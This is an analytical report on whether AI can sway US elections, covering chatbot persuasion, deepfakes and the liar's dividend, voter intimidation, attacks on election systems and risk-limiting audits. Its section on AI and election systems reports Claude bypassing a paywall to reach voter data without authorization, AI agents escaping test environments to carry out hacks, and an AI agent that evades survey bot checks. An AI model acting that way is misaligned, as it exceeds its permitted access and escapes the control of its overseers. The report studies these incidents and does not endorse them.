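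However, a chatbot can offer many more facts than a canvasser, and Kalla and Broockman studied only American elections. Lin and colleagues found much larger effects in Canada and Poland, where voters also had party labels to guide them. Rand told 404 Media that American voters had already heard far more about their candidates than Canadians had, which leaves a chatbot with less to add.

### What a persuaded voter costs

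Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. To measure the cost of starting a conversation, they bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI. About $200 of ads brought in 55 people, so each conversation cost $3.68, including roughly five cents to run the model. They assumed that one conversation in 20 has a lasting effect, which brought the cost to $74 per person persuaded. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through the survey website Prolific lowered it to $48.

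The comparison is too generous to chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video ad's effect in their experiment would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the $100 figure for ads uses the lowest answer, 1%. With the median answer, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the experiment, and they point out this imbalance.

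"Persuaded" here also means supporting a policy (lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants) rather than voting for a different candidate. However, the newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 were about 1.5 times as persuasive on that policy. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, which nobody has tested, the cost would fall to roughly $30 to $50.

Whichever estimate is right, money is probably not the main obstacle. At $2.39 to $3.68 each, the 2.1 million conversations in the example would cost between $5 million and $8 million. That is less than a tenth of what the two sides in the Texas Senate race spent on ads in about three weeks of September 2026.

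Finding 2.1 million people willing to talk is much harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If all 5 million voters in the example saw such an ad, about 44,000 would have a conversation, and about 530 would change their vote and not change it back. That would change the margin by 0.02 percentage points.

Campaigns have since found a more direct way to start conversations, by having AI chatbots text voters. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of midterm campaigns were doing this, sometimes to change voters' minds. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. At 3,500 a day, a campaign could reach the 208,000 needed for the 0.1-point race in two months. But the experiments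 tested eight or nine minutes of argument, and a few texts about what a voter cares about may have a much smaller effect on votes.

### Where a small effect might be enough

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, he would have lost. Under the worked example's assumptions, that would have taken about 22,400 conversations, in a state where almost 6 million people voted. So even a weak effect can decide a close enough race. But nobody can predict which races will be that close, so an attacker would have to target many of them. With a margin that small, many other things could also have changed the winner, such as a confusing ballot in one county.

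Primaries and ballot measures are more promising targets because voters can't rely on party labels to choose between the options. In the ballot measure campaigns that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points. They also describe clear effects in primaries, but that evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the average effect of 4.5 points has an uncertainty range of -1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero.

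Local races are also easier for an attacker to swing because fewer people vote in them. In a town where 20,000 people vote, 100 switches erase a 1-point margin. If a chatbot switches 10% of the people it talks to, because they know little about the candidates, it needs 2,500 conversations, which would cost less than $10,000 at the prices above. Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have more influence where few other messages circulate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that chatbots could give poorly funded campaigns personal contact with voters that once required large budgets and staff. An obscure local contest seems the most plausible place for AI to decide who wins.

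AI might also help campaigns find persuadable voters in larger races. Early in 2016, Working America, the group whose canvassers Kalla and Broockman studied, ran experiments to see which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on those voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this brought an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. Few campaigns can afford such experiments with human canvassers, but chatbots could make them much cheaper. However, the method found persuadable groups only in some elections.

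Other attackers may prefer to target turnout. Keeping an opponent's supporter at home closes the gap by only one vote, so the 1-point race would take 50,000 of them. But it doesn't require changing anyone's politics, since a voter may stay home because she believes a lie about the date or place of the election. Field experiments have shown that campaigns can raise turnout, so it seems less fixed than candidate choice. 404 Media reported that the AI in the American chatbot experiment also had instructions to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

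Timing also matters. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warns of last-minute attempts to deter voters, and of invented events that are hard to debunk. A paper from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy also describes deepfakes as especially risky close to election day. In the formula, if a late release leaves the effect no time to fade, the share of voters who must be reached in the 1-point race falls from 42% to 17%.

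A convincing fabricated scandal released late in a campaign might sway voters, even though late contact didn't in the field experiments. Kalla and Broockman's explanation for that result is that voters have already heard what campaigns have to tell them, whereas a fabricated scandal would be new. It would still come too late for everyone who had voted early, and it would have little time to spread.

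Some effects may also be too slow to show up in a single campaign. A chatbot that someone consults for years might gradually change how they see a party. Simon and Altay doubt that repetition adds up to much, and point out that eight months of ads had almost no effect. But Chen and colleagues (2025) expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, and ads from strangers are a poor test of that. Short experiments can't settle the question either, because if AI slowly changes what everyone thinks, it changes the control group too, and comparing the groups won't reveal the effect.

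### Why election results rarely settle the question

Nobody can rerun an election without the AI content, and comparing voters who saw it with voters who didn't can mislead because the two groups differ in other ways. If a survey found that Texans who had seen the Talarico deepfakes were more likely to vote for Paxton, that wouldn't show that the deepfakes won him votes. People who follow conservative accounts were probably more likely to see the deepfakes, and most of them would have voted for Paxton anyway. Conversely, if a campaign shows its ads mainly in places where it is losing, the ads will appear to lose it votes.

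Simon and Altay argue that if AI content had swayed large numbers of voters in 2024, it would have left traces, such as gaps between polls and results. This is a good argument against large effects, but a much smaller effect could decide a close race without showing up in the polls. Reversing a 1-point margin takes a change of only half a point in each candidate's share, while a typical poll of 1,000 people can be off by 3 points through chance alone. Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

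Effects this small are hard to detect even in a randomized experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in a close race, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group, unless they knew enough about the participants to predict most of their votes. Few campaign studies are nearly that large, which is why Kalla and Broockman had to combine dozens of them.

AI is also making online surveys less reliable. 404 Media reports that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks meant to catch automated responses. Fake participants could hide a real effect or create a false one, and anyone could use them to distort polls deliberately.

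Official vote counts avoid this problem. A campaign could text voters in randomly chosen precincts, and researchers could compare the results with those in other precincts without asking anyone how they voted. Earlier experiments of this kind tested ordinary campaign contact and found an average effect of −0.02 percentage points. A campaign that uses AI openly could run the same test on its chatbot. Covert operators have no reason to help researchers run such a test, so estimates of their effect on results will continue to depend on indirect evidence.

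## Can AI fakes damage trust in an election without changing votes?

An election also depends on the losing side accepting the result, and AI fakes could undermine that acceptance without changing any votes. Fake evidence of fraud might convince people that the winner cheated. The existence of deepfakes might also help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an effect called the liar's dividend. Fakes can also change the count without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates, by keeping people from voting with false voting information or by making them afraid to go to the polls.

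### False evidence of fraud

In June 2026, social media users shared a picture of a blue-haired "California voter" stuffing a ballot box. *This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) found that the scene was not real. Such pictures are easy to get, and tests described in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) suggest that chatbots often make them on request.

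But many of the fraud rumors that fact-checkers examined around the November midterms didn't need AI. One post claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, all marked for Democrats. Users shared it nearly 10,000 times, according to 央广网's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a roundup of debunked rumors on the website of China's state radio. The FBI said no such raid had taken place. The pictures showed ballots from San Francisco and a vehicle marked as belonging to the FBI's Atlanta office, and the account behind the post was labeled as comedy. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania* (2026) describes another post that presented a 2024 press conference as proof that investigators had just uncovered a registration fraud scheme in the state.

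Ordinary faults fed other rumors. A ballot scanner malfunction delayed the count in Westchester County, New York, and people online called it a plot against Republican voters. The Republican congressman running there said there had been "no shenanigans", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Polls* (2026). Elsewhere, posts claimed that touchscreen machines were flipping votes from Democrats to Republicans. Salina Post's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026) reports that election officials blamed user error and badly calibrated screens, and had received no more complaints than in past years.

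Fact-checkers chose these cases, so we can't use them to estimate what share of false fraud claims involves AI. But the cases fit the pattern of 2024, when crude fakes made without AI far outnumbered AI fakes. *Five False Election Rumors to Watch For* (Edlin, 2026) points out that the same false stories keep coming back. This agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that crude fakes are enough for people who already believe the story.

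AI probably helps most when a liar needs footage of a specific scene and none exists. The Russians behind the 2024 video of a man tearing up ballots in Bucks County apparently had to stage it, but today they could generate it with AI. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether AI-made footage of fraud leads people to reject a real result.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that as people learn how convincingly AI can fake a video, they become more willing to doubt any video. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then call it a deepfake, and some people will believe the denial, an advantage Chesney and Citron named the "liar's dividend". Teaching the public about deepfakes therefore also makes the excuse more plausible.

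In July 2023, a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol expressing controversial political views circulated on social media. He said that AI had produced it, but investigators found it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of how the public responded, found that people trusted Ardol's tweet less than one that carried an actual deepfake, though they were also more uncertain about Ardol's.

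Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants watched a video or read a text report of a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. They then saw either no response from the politician or a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the reply stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while the other blamed political opponents. Participants then answered whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

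Among participants who had read about the scandal, the false denial that cited uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the one that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and researchers in this field call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized.) In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even people from the other party became somewhat less hostile.

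In three of four tests, the denials did not raise support among participants who had watched the video. In the other, run in November 2022 just after the midterms, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest this was because partisan feeling was high or because more people knew about deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. If growing awareness is the reason, the liar's dividend for video has probably increased since, as Chesney and Citron's argument implies.

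These experiments are good evidence that lying about a scandal helps politicians, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. Deepfakes give people a reason to doubt videos, yet the lie worked best against text, which people have always been able to make up. In one experiment, the reply about uncertainty did only 0.06 standard deviations better than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A politician might have gained about as much from saying "I never said that" long before AI, although Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now than they used to. They found in another experiment that fact-checking can eliminate the gain.

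A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They were asked to imagine that social media users were calling the politician drunk, and then read a reply in which the politician either apologized or claimed that the video was a deepfake. On a 7-point scale of leadership ability, participants rated the two politicians 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, but about 3.0 each after the apology.

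The gap is large, but an apology confirms the accusation, which may have lowered the ratings by itself. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, which is a better test of the lie's effect. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about a sixth of the gap came from participants being more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

Grohmann and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because some of the American participants already knew the videos, and familiar material is harder to deny. If so, the excuse may work best for obscure politicians.

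### Do deepfakes make people doubt everything?

Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Axios that the main harm from AI media is that bad actors can dismiss real material, rather than that fakes will dupe people. This would be most damaging if people came to doubt genuine evidence in general, and some experiments suggest that this can happen. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to call genuine political videos fake, but no better at spotting actual fakes. Grohmann and colleagues cite two further studies in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information seem less credible.

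Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found in 2020 that people who saw a deepfake of Barack Obama were more likely to feel uncertain than to be misled.

It is also hard to check whether content is fake. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until proven real.

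But people can doubt a particular video without losing trust in the news media. Schiff and colleagues found that trust in the media was no lower when a politician falsely claimed misinformation than when the politician stayed silent. Trust was already low, with only 23% to 33% of the participants who saw no such claim saying they trusted the media. One short exposure may also be too little to change a general attitude. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on media trust either. Participants who thought the genuine video was fake trusted the media slightly less, but they may have distrusted it before they saw the video.

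Neither team asked about trust in elections. A voter who doubts a video of a candidate may still trust the people who count the ballots, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about whether deepfakes make people doubt election results.

### Lies and fears that keep people at home

The fake Biden call in New Hampshire was meant to keep voters at home with a false claim about the rules. In November 2026, some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, reported texts about polling place changes, which the county said it had not sent. Election watchdogs said they didn't know who had sent the texts or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone, according to Deccan Chronicle.

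Anyone can write a text like that without AI, but AI adds the ability to produce many local versions that look authentic. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), a guide for election staff, gives the example of a fake post that seems to come from a real Virginia news outlet and tells voters they must pay to park at the polls. Residents of a small town would have trouble checking this claim, because the local press might not report such a minor change even if it were true.

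Other fakes could frighten people. A video that circulated in September 2026 showed masked police officers walking around a polling station and watching people vote. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Masked Police Officers Walking Around Polling Station* (2026) identified it as AI-made. *PolitiFact Reports Fear Over ICE at Polls* (2026) describes a similar AI video of immigration agents at a voting site. It also mentions a University of California San Diego survey from that month, in which 40% of respondents thought immigration officers were very or somewhat likely to appear at polls in their area.

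The video can't explain most of that fear, because the real news gave people reasons for it. Trump administration officials said they had no plans to send agents to polling places in large numbers, but did not rule out sending some in particular circumstances. Users who shared the video claimed it showed what Trump wanted for the midterms. Some of them may have meant it as a warning, but a warning like this can also scare voters it is meant to protect away from the polls.

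Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* argues that a fake meant to frighten voters can work on people who don't fully believe it. Someone who sees a clip of armed men outside her polling place may suspect it is fake and still decide voting isn't worth the risk. This is plausible, and it makes fear different from persuasion, which requires a voter to accept an argument. But the article relies on imagined scenarios rather than measured effects on turnout, and intimidation may make some voters more determined to vote.

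### What election officials report

The best figures on what American election officials fear come from the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), which 834 local officials answered in January and February.

| Worry or experience | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Worried that false information online makes their job harder or more dangerous | 74% |
| Worried that AI makes their job harder or more dangerous | 63% |
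| Worried about the safety of colleagues | 52% |
| Worried about interference by political leaders | 50% |
| Worried about politically motivated investigations of officials | 45% |
| Have experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job | 32% |

Fewer than one in ten invited officials took part. The center weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, but officials who had been harassed may still have been more likely to respond.

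The AI figure measures officials' worry, and the published results don't include how many had dealt with an AI fake. Some may have been thinking of other problems, such as chatbots that give voters wrong information. Lia Merivaki, a political scientist at Washington State University, presented other survey data shortly before the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that, in her data, officials worry mainly about AI's accuracy on election matters and about AI content undermining public trust.

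The threats are better documented. Of the 14% of officials who reported being threatened, 65% were threatened in person, most commonly at the office. The share reporting threats, harassment or abuse was down from 38% in 2025, even though AI tools improved greatly over that year. This drop doesn't suggest that AI is the main cause, but the earlier survey came soon after a presidential election, when tempers may have been higher.

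### Did the distrust come before AI?

The best-known rejection of an American election result happened without generative AI. Donald Trump claimed that fraud had cost him the 2020 election, and his supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) says that political leaders and others unhappy with results have scapegoated election officials since at least 2020. The center has challenged Trump's election policies in court, so it is not neutral, but its account fits this timeline.

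Politicians also dismissed genuine evidence before deepfakes were common. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. When Chesney and Citron described the liar's dividend, they expected it to add to distrust of the news, which Trump and sympathetic broadcasters were already encouraging.

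Trust in US elections rose as AI tools spread, which suggests that AI isn't the main cause of distrust. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of voters who said the election had been run well rose from 59% after the 2020 election to 88% after the 2024 election. Among Trump's voters, it rose from 21% to 93%. Trump lost in 2020 and won in 2024, which explains this change far better than any development in AI.

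So the rival explanation is mostly right about the past, and Persily describes AI as worsening a loss of faith that was already under way. But no losing candidate has rejected the result of a US presidential election since AI video became realistic. If one does, supporters could produce convincing fake footage of fraud within minutes. The candidate's own claim would probably still matter most, because millions of people believed the 2020 election was stolen without any such footage.

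Officials may also find it harder to correct the record than they did in 2024. In PBS's *Election officials sound alarm over political interference in midterms*, the journalist Jen Fifield says that the people local officials trusted at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, have left. The administration has replaced them with people who have questioned the 2020 result, and some officials no longer trust the agency to help them. Three-quarters of the officials in the Brennan Center's survey had received no extra state or local resources to make up for the federal cuts.

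## Can AI help attackers break into election systems?

An attacker who breaks into the computers that run an election might keep people from voting or change the totals without persuading anyone, whereas a false story about a rigged count works only if people believe it.

### What there is to attack

An American election runs on several separate systems. The list of election infrastructure from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, includes registration databases, voting systems, the computers that tally and report votes, storage sites and polling places. The list doesn't name officials' email accounts, but attackers can use them to get into the other systems.

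| System | What it does | What an attack could cause | Could it alter the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter registration database | Records who may vote, and where | Voters find their records missing or wrong | No, but some people may not vote |
| Electronic poll book | Lets poll workers check voters in | Long lines | No, but some people may not vote |
| Voting machine | Records a voter's choices, or prints them on a ballot | Wrong choices, or machines out of service | Yes |
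| Counting machine | Scans ballots and adds up votes | Wrong totals, or a late count | Yes, unless someone checks the paper |
| Results website | Shows unofficial totals on election night | False or missing results | No |
| Officials' email accounts | Carry passwords, files and instructions | Leaks, fake instructions, access to other systems | Not directly |

Most of these attacks would cause delay and confusion. KJLH's *Declassified documents touted by Trump* summarizes several intelligence reports on the subject that the White House declassified in July 2026. In one, from January 2020, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, warned that attackers could change voter registration data. Some voters might then have to cast provisional ballots, which officials count only after confirming that the person is eligible to vote. The council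 thought an attack on the counting systems could delay results but probably wouldn't affect the final, certified totals.

Delays can still lower turnout. Some voters will go home if they face a three-hour line, and an attacker could disable poll books only in areas where one party is strong.

False results can also do harm before anyone corrects them. During Ukraine's 2014 presidential election, hackers planted software that would have made the election commission's website show a far-right candidate as the winner. The attack didn't affect the ballots, and staff removed the software shortly before the results were due, but Russian state television reported the false result anyway.

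### Break-ins so far

Attackers have tried to get into the voter registration databases of all 50 states and have succeeded in at least 20 over the past decade, according to CISA's September 2026 election security plan, as described in *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026). *Voter Registration Database Protections Are Resilient* (Brennan Center, 2026) finds no evidence that anyone corrupted these systems in any past election. The two findings are compatible because an intruder can copy a voter list without changing it.

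In 2016, Russian hackers got into election infrastructure in two states and copied voter data from one, according to the council's January 2020 report. In 2020, according to a US indictment, Iranian hackers copied data on more than 100,000 voters from a state website and sent Democratic voters threatening emails in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The Iranian intrusion didn't alter any votes, but it was part of an attempt to influence voters.

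A stolen voter list is also less valuable than it sounds, since American political consultants routinely buy such lists, according to the Reuters report *Donald Trump accuses Beijing of election interference* in The Jerusalem Post. In July 2026 President Trump accused China of illicitly obtaining about 220 million voter records and trying to fabricate ballots for Joe Biden in 2020. *Many allegations, little evidence* (Frontado, 2026) found that the declassified files showed Chinese actors holding data on millions of voters, but that several files described the data as public, commercially bought or previously leaked. The files contained no evidence that China had altered voter rolls or interfered with the count.

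Investigators have not found that any foreign government changed votes or counts in a US election. For 2020, the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) reported no indications that a foreign actor tried to alter registration, voting, counting or the reporting of results. Hackers broke into some state and local government networks, but the council judged that these break-ins were part of wider campaigns against US networks and not aimed at the election. The Justice and Homeland Security departments reached the same conclusion in a separate report, quoted by Defense Daily. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) extends the finding to past US elections generally.

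This is good evidence that no large operation took place, because one would have had to escape detection by intelligence agencies, network monitoring and audits. It is weaker evidence against small operations. In August 2020 the council judged that hostile actors could manipulate counting systems "on a localized basis". A changed total in a county race that nobody audited might never be discovered.

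Huseman (2026), in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*, found small glitches but few major problems nationally in the November 2026 midterms. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, reports unsuccessful attempts on one state's online election services and five surges of traffic to the tool that helps its voters find a drop box. KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026) describes an attack on Washington State's drop box map, which officials blocked. These may be the same incident. Losing such a map would inconvenience voters, but they could find a drop box in other ways.

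### Has anyone used AI in an attack on an election system?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of attackers using AI to break into a registration database, a poll book or a counting system. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that AI tools contributed to a rise in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it stops responding, on election websites before the 2024 election. The institute gives no evidence for AI's role, and hackers carried out such attacks long before they had language models.

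The closest thing to a confirmed case did not involve an attacker. In October 2026, Anthropic and Georgia officials disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia voter data without human authorization, according to Raw Story's *Horror as rogue AI smashes through paywall to grab voter data* (2026). Claude had been working on an internal task and obtained aggregate vote counts. Compton's *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (2026) reports that, according to Georgia officials, the data was publicly available through a state data hub and Claude had not reached voter files or the registration system. The officials saw no foul play, according to Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026).

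Nobody's vote or registration was at risk, so calling this an attack on an election would be misleading. It is better evidence that AI agents can get around a barrier without being told to. An agent that did the same with access to more sensitive systems could do real damage by accident.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that AI has played no part. Investigators can often see that someone got in and what they took, but a break-in planned by an AI can look much like one planned by a person. The clearest reports of AI-assisted hacking come from AI developers who found it in their own users' accounts, but these developers can't see what attackers do with open-weight models.

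### What AI adds

AI can help attackers find software flaws faster. These flaws are programming mistakes that let an outsider do something the designers meant to prevent, and finding a serious one used to take an expert days or weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic kept the model from general release and offered it first to organizations that maintain important software. CISA says election software has the same security problems as most other software, so it has no special protection against attackers who use AI this way.

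The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether the same model could carry out a whole attack. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded network would be harder to take over. But some county election offices are not well guarded, and developers have since released more capable models.

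AI also writes convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 by sending emails to 101 volunteers. An AI that researched each person and wrote the message by itself got 54% to click a link, compared with 12% for ordinary junk messages. Human experts' emails also got 54% but took much more labor. This matters for elections because officials' work requires them to open attachments from strangers, such as candidates and voters.

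AI's largest effect may be to reduce the skilled labor an attack needs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, including government agencies. The group got into only a few of them, and Claude's reports of its findings sometimes included passwords that didn't work. By the summer of 2026, groups of AI agents had escaped their test environments and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks, according to an Atlantic passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). No public evidence links either episode to an election system.

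Together, these abilities help most against online systems, meaning registration databases, websites and email. The United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), and many are too small to employ a security specialist. A skilled hacker would rarely have bothered with most of them, but an attacker with capable AI agents and enough computing power to run them could try to break into all of them.

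Defenders can use the same tools. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* that security specialists used AI to find a flaw in logistics software that an independent agency for election information relies on. In principle, defenders have the advantage because they can search their own code before an attacker does. But finding a flaw helps them only if they can fix it, and election offices are slow to make fixes.

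### What protects the voter rolls

Someone who deletes voters from a database will probably not get far before officials notice. If thousands of people don't receive their mail ballots in October, or show up to vote early and find they aren't on the rolls, officials have time to restore the records from a backup before Election Day. The Brennan Center reports that every state regularly backs up its database and that most keep an encrypted copy offline.

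A voter whose record is still wrong can cast a provisional ballot. This works well for a few hundred people but would work much less well for 100,000 on the same day, because polling places could run out of forms and officials would need days to check them all. The most worrying attack would therefore hit many counties at once, close to Election Day, and AI would reduce the number of people needed to carry it out.

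### Why the count is harder to change

The databases are separate from the systems that record and count votes, so breaking into one doesn't give an attacker access to the other. States and counties also use different equipment, and officials generally keep counting machines off the internet. To change a statewide result, an attacker would have to get into many systems in the right places and change the counts by a believable amount.

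AI weakens only part of this protection. It can do the work of studying many different systems, but it can't reach a machine with no network connection unless a person or a device carries something in. Coker notes that CISA's plan warns that an insider could make unauthorized changes, or a worker could plug in a memory device without knowing that it holds malicious files. Recruiting an insider exposes an attacker to the kind of risk that using software was supposed to avoid.

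Paper ballots protect the count even if other defenses fail. A hacker can change the total that a scanner reports but not the marks on paper in a locked box. This protection works only if officials check the paper, and they can use a risk-limiting audit to determine how many ballots to check.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong winner. At a 5% risk limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong result.

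The simplest kind, a ballot-polling audit, keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the machines report that Smith beat Jones 52.5% to 47.5%. Each ballot for Smith multiplies the score by 1.05, and each ballot for Jones multiplies it by 0.95. When the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit, the audit stops and Smith's win stands.

If Smith and Jones had really tied, the two kinds of ballot would be equally common and the multipliers would average exactly 1. The score would be a fair bet, and a fair bet that starts at 1 reaches 20 at most one time in 20. If Jones had really won, Smith's chance would be smaller still. But if the reported result is right, Smith's ballots are slightly more common and the score gradually climbs. For a margin *m*, written as a fraction, its logarithm grows by about *m*²/2 per ballot. Reaching 20 therefore takes, on average, about:

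ballots = 2 × ln(1/0.05) / *m*² ≈ 6 / *m*²

For a 5-point margin this gives 6 / 0.0025, or about 2,400 ballots, and for a 1-point margin 6 / 0.0001, or about 60,000. *BRAVO*, the 2012 paper by Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates that introduced this method, has a fuller formula that gives roughly 2,415 and 60,010. These are averages, and an unlucky draw can require many more ballots.

A ballot-comparison audit, in which officials compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it, needs far fewer ballots. To reverse a 1-point margin by switching votes, a hacker would have to misrecord at least one ballot in 200. The chance that 600 random ballots would include none of the misrecorded ones is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

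| Margin | Ballot-polling audit | Ballot-comparison audit, if every ballot matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 60 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 120 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 600 |
| 0.1 points | 6 million | 6,000 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the electorate until the sample becomes a large share of the ballots. In a 1-point race with 5 million voters, a sample of 60,000 ballots is just over 1% of the total. In a town where 20,000 people voted, officials may as well count every ballot.

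Georgia did that on a much larger scale in 2020. Biden led Trump there by about 0.24 percentage points, so the formula required checking around a million ballots. Officials instead confirmed Biden's win by counting all 5 million or so ballots by hand, a check that even a hacker using the best AI in the world would have faced.

### Where the protection is thin

Voting machine software usually needs official certification, and changing it can require new testing, so election offices may leave a known flaw unfixed rather than risk using uncertified software. In its plan, CISA attributes election offices' trouble with fixing flaws partly to outdated certification rules, and urges officials to allow security updates without affecting certification. *How Secure Are US Elections?* (Townsend 2026) also lists unpatched machines among the main weaknesses. This problem was tolerable when flaws were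 slow to find. If AI finds them in hours and certification still takes months, AI will help attackers much more than it helps election offices.

Townsend also points to ballots that are counted from a code voters can't read. In some places, people vote on a touchscreen machine that prints their choices in words and in a QR code. The scanner counts the QR code, so a hacked machine could print "Smith" in words but encode a vote for Jones. A hand audit of the printed words would catch this.

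If a voting machine prints the wrong candidate on a paper ballot and the vote is counted for that candidate, an audit can't catch the error because the paper agrees with the count. Only the voter could notice. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested whether voters would do so in a mock election in 2020, using machines that changed one vote on every printed ballot. Only 6.6% of voters told a poll worker. That rate would still produce many complaints in a large election, but officials might attribute them to voters' mistakes.

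Some places lack paper records or a proper audit. Nearly all American votes now leave a paper record, but in 2024 Louisiana still used paperless machines for most in-person voting. According to America 2.0, every state audits its results. Even if that is right, many of these audits check a fixed share of ballots or precincts whatever the margin, which is too small a sample for a close race. Risk-limiting audits also tend to cover only one or a few contests. A changed count would therefore be most likely to escape notice in the same local races that seem easiest to sway with a chatbot.

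Publishing more data for audits can put ballot secrecy at risk. Fortune's *'It’s really embarrassing that this is still a possibility'* (2026) reports that AI could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment to match voters to their ballots. That wouldn't change the count, but it would let someone check how a person had voted and pay or punish them for it. Researchers had disclosed the flaw in 2022, and by October 2026 Georgia had begun removing identifying details from its public ballot records, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Link Georgia Voters To Their Ballots* (2026).

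### Less help from CISA

Federal help with election security began after the Russian intrusions of 2016. The Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, and Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the next year (Brennan Center testimony, 2026). CISA gave small election offices the services of a security department for free. It tested their systems for weaknesses, ran emergency drills and passed on warnings.

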